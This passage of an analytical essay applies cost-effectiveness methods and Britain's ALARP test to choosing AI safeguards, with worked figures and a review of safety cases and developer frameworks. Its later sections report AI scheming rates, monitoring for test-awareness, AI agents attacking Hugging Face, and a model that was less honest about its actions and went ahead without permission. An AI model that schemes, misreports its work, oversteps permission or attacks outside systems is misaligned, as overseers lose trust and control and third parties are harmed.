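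The experiment cannot show whether people assume they should choose the option most likely to be best. Kale and colleagues used only symmetrical distributions with equal spreads, so the team more likely to score higher always had the higher average too. In contrast, the conflict between the filter and weight security comes from skewed benefits. The best evidence for this second error, choosing by the probability of being best, is the tutorial for health economists that calls it common in practice, but that is an observation about analysts and doesn't measure how readers respond.

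### What committees do with the figure

NICE committees have routinely received probabilities of cost-effectiveness since 2004, and their decisions are public. In *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013) collected 31 decisions whose documents stated the probability. NICE recommended 2 of the 10 treatments with a probability below 40% and 17 of the 21 with a higher one. The researchers concluded that 40% was a clear cut-off and that applicants should pay more attention to the probability. One of them worked for the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the other consulted for the industry.

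The study does not establish a clear cut-off. Only five probabilities fell between 40% and 50%, and NICE approved three of those treatments and refused two, so the data cannot distinguish a cut-off of 40% from one of 50%. The probabilities also refer to different values of λ. Most importantly, the study did not control for the cost-effectiveness ratio. A treatment with a ratio below λ usually has a probability above 50%, so a committee that looked only at the ratio would produce much the same pattern.

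Weight security is the kind of case that could separate the two explanations. Its ratio is far below a λ of 10, but it is worth its cost in only 20% of draws, so a committee guided by the ratio would approve it and one with a 40% cut-off would refuse it. Without such cases, low approval rates at low probabilities do not show that committees make the third error, because the treatments may have been poor value.

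*The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2014) did control for the cost-effectiveness ratio. In its regression of appraisals published up to the end of 2011, the ratio alone correctly predicted 82% of decisions. Adding variables for uncertainty and for the use of probabilistic sensitivity analysis improved the predictions slightly, but neither variable was statistically significant. Two of the same economists had earlier analysed fewer decisions and found that uncertainty mattered.

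The null result is weak, because uncertainty is hard to code. Dakin and colleagues left it out of their first model for lack of a consistent measure. A summary by HERC, the Oxford research centre that published the paper, adds that the study had no measure of the extent of clinical uncertainty. Other studies point in different directions:

- *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined 29 NICE appraisals of cancer drugs from 2014 to 2016. Every appraisal discussed uncertainty, but the decisions did not appear to reflect how much of it there was.
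- *Role of economic evidence in coverage decision-making in South Korea* allowed for the ratio and found that the odds of acceptance for "very uncertain" submissions were 0.003 times those of the comparison group. The interval ran from nearly zero to 0.085, and some other estimates in the model were so imprecise that the figure is only a sign of direction. Submissions that were merely "uncertain" did not differ significantly.
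- *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* (2026) found that a low risk of bias in the trials raised the odds of a NICE recommendation about fivefold, with an interval from 1.2 to 24.

These studies measure uncertainty as a category or by the quality of the trials. None of them tests whether the stated probability of cost-effectiveness predicts decisions once the cost-effectiveness ratio is known, so the question remains open for the committees with the most experience of that probability.

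Dakin and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Tappenden and colleagues in which uncertainty significantly affected individual NICE committee members' choices between hypothetical treatments. Dakin and colleagues also cite interviews in which some members described considering clinical effectiveness first and cost only if a treatment passed that test. Such members might give little weight to a single probability that combines effectiveness and cost.

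Neither finding shows what members understand by "an 80% probability of being cost-effective". Much of the literature on this consists of analysts' own judgements. For example, *Communicating the parameter uncertainty in the IQWiG efficiency frontier to decision-makers* (2015) found that most established plots are not always easy to interpret under Germany's approach to economic evaluation. The clarity ratings by Wolff and colleagues and the warnings by Mbuagbaw and colleagues are also analysts' judgements.

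NICE's experience may also be a poor guide to AI developers. An independent group reviews the figures that drug companies submit to NICE, and a committee then discusses them. A developer's safety team may produce the probability and act on it with no such check.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers and regulators may hesitate to publish uncertain figures for fear of losing credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts about unemployment, migration, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others saw the number with a sentence stating that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

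Across four experiments, adding a numeric range to an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Describing the uncertainty in words, without figures, lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. In a further experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated a story about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

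Estimates of AI harm are forecasts, and people might react differently to forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave some of 2,309 British adults a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the following week. Adding a range from 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in the number. In a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries about current hospital admissions, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, and the vague statement reduced it more.

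These results support publishing the interval around a safeguard's effect instead of a general warning that the estimates are uncertain. They are less informative about whether readers use the interval. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people did not rate the number as significantly more or less certain. Without context, readers may likewise see little difference between an expected value of perfect information of $2 million and one of $20 million. The texts also concerned single quantities, so it is unclear whether readers would still trust a ranking that gave its first choice a 20% probability of being best.

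### An experiment on safeguards

None of these experiments gave people a stated probability of being best and then varied the size of the benefit. A simple experiment could do this with two versions of the four safeguards, the original and the one in which weight security averts only 4 deaths in a severe draw. At a λ of 10, every probability and rank is the same in both versions, but the expected net benefit of weight security falls from 34 to 2, while the filter's stays at 20.

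Each participant would see both versions, in random order and under neutral names for the options. The researchers would assign people at random to one of five reports: expected net benefits alone, the probabilities of being best alone, or the net benefits together with the probabilities, the rank table or the expected losses. Everyone would then answer four questions:

1. How much better or worse is the filter than weight security on average? The answers are 14 worse in the original version and 18 better in the changed one. People who saw only the probabilities would have to guess, and their guesses would show how large a benefit they read into 80%.
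2. Which option would you buy? If more people choose the filter in the original version when the probabilities appear beside the net benefits, then the probabilities are acting as a recommendation, contrary to Al's defence.
3. Which options would you drop before collecting more evidence? A rise in the share who drop weight security once they see its 20% would document the third error.
4. What is the most you would pay for a study that removed all the uncertainty? The correct limits are 20 and 2.

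Participants should earn a bonus based on the average result over the ten draws. If the bonus depended on one draw picked at random, a cautious person could sensibly choose the filter because it always gives 20, and the researchers could not tell whether the choice came from caution or misreading.

The sample should include regulators and safety staff at AI developers as well as online volunteers. Each report needs about 93 people to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share who choose weight security. Testing all five reports would therefore take 465 people, who would be easy to recruit online but difficult to recruit among specialists. The specialists could instead be tested on only two reports, the net benefits with and without the probabilities. This would take 186 people and still test the second and third errors. If their answers matched those of the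 online volunteers on the same two reports, researchers would have some reason to trust cheaper online tests of the other formats.

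## What a safety case has to show

A safeguard can come first on every ranking measure and still leave too much risk. Acceptability curves, rank tables and expected losses all compare options with one another, but in a safety case a developer has to argue that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, which requires judging the absolute risk that remains. The developer must also decide whether to add another safeguard, and that does require a comparison with the safeguards it already has.

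### How much risk remains

The next table shows how many deaths remain each year under some of the safeguard packages, with the same assumptions about how safeguards combine.

| Package | Deaths remaining, ordinary draw | Deaths remaining, severe draw | Expected deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 4 | 30 | 9.2 |
| Output filter | 1 | 27 | 6.2 |
| Weight security | 3.5 | 10 | 4.8 |
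| Filter and weight security | 0.9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| All three safeguards | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

Weight security has the highest expected net benefit of any single safeguard, but it leaves 4.8 expected deaths a year. All three safeguards together still leave 2.1. Whether a regulator should accept either figure depends on a limit that the earlier calculations don't include.

Suppose the system could also be misused in a way that no safeguard affects, causing another 50 deaths a year. Every option would keep the same net benefit, rank, probability of being best and expected loss, because the safeguards would avert the same number of deaths. But with all three safeguards in place, expected deaths would rise from 2.1 to 52.1 a year.

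Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), judges whether a risk is tolerable separately from whether reducing it is worth the cost. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extends criteria for tolerable risk from the nuclear industry to other industries. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for inspectors, states that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. A company may therefore have to stop an activity even after taking every safety measure that is worth its cost.

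The unit a regulator uses for its limit matters too. HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. Thirty expected deaths a year, spread evenly over a country of 60 million people, is a risk of one in two million per person. That looks negligible, even if the expected deaths come from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 30,000. HSE believes that large numbers of deaths at one time should count for more, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A safety case that gives only expected deaths doesn't show whether they would come from one large event or many small ones.

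AI developers seldom set limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. These thresholds don't limit how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. The developer ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term and had no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The evaluation recommends stating the largest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, and notes that the developer will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one. O'Brien and Briggs made the same argument about λ.

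Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their system and the risk under a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the baselines vary between developers. Some baselines can hide all of the risk. If two rival systems each cause 9.2 expected deaths a year, and users would simply switch from one to the other, each developer can use the other's system as its baseline and report a marginal risk of zero, so neither would have to add a safeguard.

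### The British test of reasonable practicability

British law requires many employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to the judgment, as quoted in HSE's guidance, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the risk alone only after showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it.

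Under HSE's calculation, a company may refuse a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than the disproportion factor. The checklist works through a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and each injury at a lower amount, so eliminating the risk of an explosion would be worth £9,283 over the life of the plant. At a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

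HSE has no formula for the factor, which can be anything "upwards of 1" and rises with the risk. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely for the plant. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give the rules of thumb that its nuclear directorate took from a 1987 public inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate.

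The test as a whole runs as follows:

1. The company adopts established good practice. It cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid this unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.
2. It lists further measures and combinations of measures, and compares each with the present situation.
3. It rules out those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
4. From the rest, it adopts the option that leaves the least risk.

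Step 4 differs from choosing by net benefit. A developer that maximised net benefit would stop at the filter and weight security, because adding account checks costs 1.18 times the expected benefit. The British test, however, requires all three safeguards at any factor above 1.18.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety measure only if it costs no more than it is worth, while some regulators read ALARP as requiring measures that cost substantially more. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve this conflict. HSE defends the bias towards safety partly as an allowance for error, since estimates of risk are imprecise and errors have worse consequences where the risk is high. This is a reasonable argument for requiring some measures that cost more than their benefit, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a limit of 2 times the benefit and a limit of 10 times.

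The test also restricts which costs count. HSE excludes a company's ability to pay, so a small AI developer could not refuse weight security by arguing that only a large one can afford it. HSE includes only costs that the company itself bears and that are necessary for the measure, so a developer could not bundle weight security with an unneeded extra to make it look too expensive. Lost production counts in full unless the company can make up the output later, in which case only the interest on the delayed income and some running costs count.

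That last rule would be disputed for AI. A safeguard that delays a model's release by two months defers some income and loses the rest to competitors, and the developer is best placed to argue that the loss is large. Excluding other people's costs is also awkward. If an output filter refuses a legitimate medical question, the cost to the user is left out of the test unless the developer loses revenue.

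Pipeline companies still use the test. In January 2026, UKOPA, the association of British onshore pipeline operators, updated the examples and the value of preventing a death in its guide *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

### Proposals to apply the test to AI

The most direct proposal for frontier AI is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), from the University of York. It argues that AI safety cases use the name from older industries but not enough of the method. Many AI safety cases try to show that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because its engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument.

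Risk assessments combine probability and severity. Feakins and colleagues argue that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, so no assessment could ever find the risk acceptable. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy a system once the effort of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

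This test doesn't work if the severity is infinite. No finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, whatever factor is used, so the developer would have to adopt every measure that lowers the chance of extinction at all, including never building the system. The test needs a finite value, and even then it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. At $10 million per death, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth $80 million, and one that lowers it by one in a trillion is worth $80,000. For such risks, a limit on the probability may be more useful than a comparison of costs and benefits.

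*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test more narrowly, to the use of complex models such as neural networks in safety-critical engineering. It defines model risk as the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs, and includes a model's downstream benefits so that engineers can compare it with the alternatives. It warns that too much pessimism blocks useful technology and too much optimism leads to disasters. HSE's checklist is less even-handed because it offsets only the benefits that come from the safety measure.

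The test is harder to apply to AI than to a mine for two reasons. The first is the lack of established good practice. HSE expects good practice to settle most everyday cases, so companies rarely have to calculate anything, though it warns that a practice isn't necessarily good just because a whole industry follows it. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no established regulations or standards from which developers could derive safety requirements. Developers would therefore have to justify more of their choices with explicit estimates, which are the weakest part of AI risk management.

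The other difficulty is scale, because one AI model can serve many products. The British rail regulator, ORR, wants companies to judge disproportion separately for each activity that could cause harm. If the cost of a precaution is proportionate on one machine, the company must take it on every such machine, however large the total bill. By the same reasoning, a developer with ten products could not refuse to add filters just because ten filters are expensive. It would have to compare the cost of each filter with the harm it would avert in that product. Weight security protects all ten products at once, so its whole cost should be compared with the harm averted in all of them.

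HSE also limits what a company can treat as fixed. It expects that it will rarely have to accept a dangerous design, and would do so only if the core of the business were impossible without that design. AI developers would now find it hard to argue that models need live internet access during training, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without it.

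### An acceptability curve against the disproportion factor

The British test can use the same draws as the acceptability curve. A safeguard passes in a given draw if

F × λ × ΔE ≥ ΔC

where F is the disproportion factor, ΔE is the number of extra deaths averted compared with the safeguards already in place, and ΔC is the extra cost. The factor simply multiplies λ, so a λ of 10 with a factor of 3 gives the same answers as a λ of 30 with no factor. Plotting the share of draws in which the safeguard passes against F therefore gives an ordinary acceptability curve for two options with a new scale on the horizontal axis. The rescaling also means that a developer can offset a generous factor by choosing a low λ, so a report needs to state both.

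The table shows the curves for three possible additions at λ = 10. The extra costs include the 1 for making safeguards work together.

| | Add the filter to weight security | Add weight security to the filter | Add account checks to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Benefit in an ordinary draw | 26.25 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| Benefit in a severe draw | 10 | 180 | 5.4 |
| Expected benefit | 23 | 37 | 4.2 |
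| Share of draws that pass at a factor of 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Share at a factor of 2 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Share at a factor of 8.8 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest factor at which the expected benefit covers the cost | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

Adding the filter passes in every draw at factors of 1.1 and above. Adding weight security passes in only 20% of draws until the factor reaches 8.8, although it has the highest expected benefit of the three and costs less than a third of that benefit. If a regulator required only safeguards that passed in more than half of the draws, a developer with a filter could refuse to add weight security at a factor of 2 or 3. The developer would have to add it at a factor of 10, HSE's rule of thumb for high risks to the public.

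A majority rule would also make the outcome depend on which safeguard the developer bought first. At a factor of 3, a developer that began with weight security would have to add the filter, leaving 2.5 expected deaths a year. One that began with the filter could stop there, leaving 6.2. If the test used expected benefit instead, either developer would end up with both safeguards.

The majority rule also reverses the burden of proof in the *Edwards* judgment, which requires the owner to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. A rule closer to the judgment would let a developer refuse a safeguard only if its cost was disproportionate in, say, 95% of the draws. Weight security's cost is disproportionate in 80% of them at a factor of 3, so the developer would have to add it. But this rule can require safeguards with little expected benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs 11 and brings a benefit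 of 4 in one draw out of ten and nothing in the rest. At a factor of 3, its cost is disproportionate in only 90% of the draws, so the developer could not refuse it, although the cost is 27.5 times the expected benefit.

HSE expects a company to vary the inputs to its analysis rather than count draws, particularly when using the analysis to argue that further measures aren't reasonably practicable. The checklist warns that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a cost exceeds the allowed multiple of the benefit by less than that factor, it is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure, unless the company has already used the extreme value.

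This gives some protection against an analyst who overlooks the severe draws. In an ordinary draw, adding weight security to the filter costs 8.8 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, that is 2.9 times the limit, just under the margin of 3, so HSE would not find the case for refusal compelling. But this protection is a matter of luck, because the benefit of weight security is 144 times larger in a severe draw than in an ordinary one, and a margin of 3 would not normally cover that gap. HSE acknowledges in a footnote that uncertainty is generally greatest for events that are less likely but have worse consequences.

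Threshold analysis is more informative here. The expected benefit of adding weight security to the filter depends on the probability, *p*, that the situation is severe:

expected benefit = 1.25 × (1 − *p*) + 180 × *p*

This covers the cost of 11 when *p* is above 5.5% at a disproportion factor of 1, and above 1.4% at a factor of 3. At a factor of 10 it covers the cost whatever *p* is. A regulator using a factor of 3 would therefore only need experts to agree that the probability of a severe situation is above 1.4%. The corresponding limit for replacing the filter with weight security was higher, at 12.8%, because the developer would lose the filter's protection in ordinary situations.

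### Confidence figures in safety arguments

Feakins and colleagues observe that the vast majority of analyses in AI safety cases so far are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI because it is so uncertain. Their discussion of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, shows where numbers could be used. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat this reduction as an implicit safety argument, in which the remaining scheming may be part of the risk that the developer accepts.

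A few researchers want each safety case to include the probability that its conclusion is true. Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that standards for cars and aircraft software define how much checking a given level of risk requires, while AI developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. For systems that pose lower risks, a confidence figure could help an engineer judge when to stop checking. The paper's example is an inability argument, in this case that a system cannot give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues expect more capable systems to need stronger arguments, such as that the developer's controls would prevent harm or that the system itself is trustworthy.

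A safety case involves a choice between safeguards when the developer argues from control, and the argument then needs estimates of how well each safeguard works. Inability arguments don't involve this choice, because a system that cannot cause harm needs no safeguards.

A confidence figure for such an argument has to combine the confidence in each of its parts. Suppose the conclusion needs five claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If errors in the claims are unrelated, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the developer can say only that it is between 75% and 95%:

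1 − (sum of the probabilities that each claim is false) ≤ P(all claims are true) ≤ P(the least certain claim is true)

The upper end applies if the claims tend to fail together, for example because they all rest on the same tests and the model behaved differently during testing. Such correlation raises the confidence figure but makes the system less safe, because several layers of protection would fail at once. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the five claims don't establish the conclusion, for example because the developer has overlooked a route to harm.

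Even a correct confidence figure doesn't show how bad things are when the conclusion is false, a fault Groot Koerkamp and colleagues also found in the acceptability curve. If a regulator set a limit of 5 deaths a year, all five packages in the first table, including no added safeguard, would meet it in exactly 80% of draws. A developer that had added no safeguards could therefore claim the same confidence as one that had added all three, even though 30 people would die in the severe draws without safeguards and about 8 with all three.

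A limit of 10 deaths a year would separate the packages, because weight security and every package that includes it meet that limit in all ten draws, while the filter alone still meets it in 80%. One remedy is therefore to report confidence at several limits, which amounts to plotting the probability of exceeding each number of deaths. Deciding whether to stop testing also requires an estimate of the likely loss. With the filter and weight security in place, the expected value of perfect information for the choice of package is about $8 million, so a developer might keep testing at a level of confidence that would justify stopping if less were at stake.

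Feakins and colleagues also warn of what safety engineers call "paper safety", when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A precise confidence figure could make this worse, because a developer under pressure to release a model can adjust five judgements of 95% more easily than a test result.

### What developers report

Legal duties have begun to affect what AI companies publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May to explain how the company's practices fit those laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models used only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

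In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

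The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of such recognition that would block further work. A live monitoring system should be able to pause a training run before it leads to harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

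The guidelines' most relevant section for safeguards covers residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has acted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi lists "residual risk completeness" among the headings, along with written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and technical staff to the approvers, and worries that the approach depends on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

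The reaction to the guidelines shows how easily people confuse the two questions in a safety case. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and promises only to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the public expects a guarantee that training will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Minimising incidents is close to the British test, while a guarantee is an absolute limit. HSE would apply the limit first. But a guarantee of no interference at all would be stricter than the rules for nuclear power, where, as Feakins and colleagues note, some risk of a radiological spill always remains. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

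The release of GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled in September. According to press reports that thezvi quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests, where it was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Doing worse than the previous model is a good reason to hold back a new one, but it does not establish that the previous model was safe enough.

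By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four layers of protection, whose importance changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During training, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model has wider access. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

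A safety case should assess safeguards in combination rather than separately. After its AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It now also monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal use in which they can operate tools.

However, sufficiency is an absolute standard, so a company can meet it while leaving out another layer that is well worth its cost. To pass the British test as well, a safety case would have to list the measures the company considered and refused, with the cost, expected benefit and disproportion factor for each. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar duty in older industries, where developers must document every action they take on residual risks and a named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left. In the invented example,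 a developer with the filter and weight security would have to list account checks as a refused measure, and it could not defend that refusal even at a factor of 2, the lowest of HSE's rules of thumb for the public.
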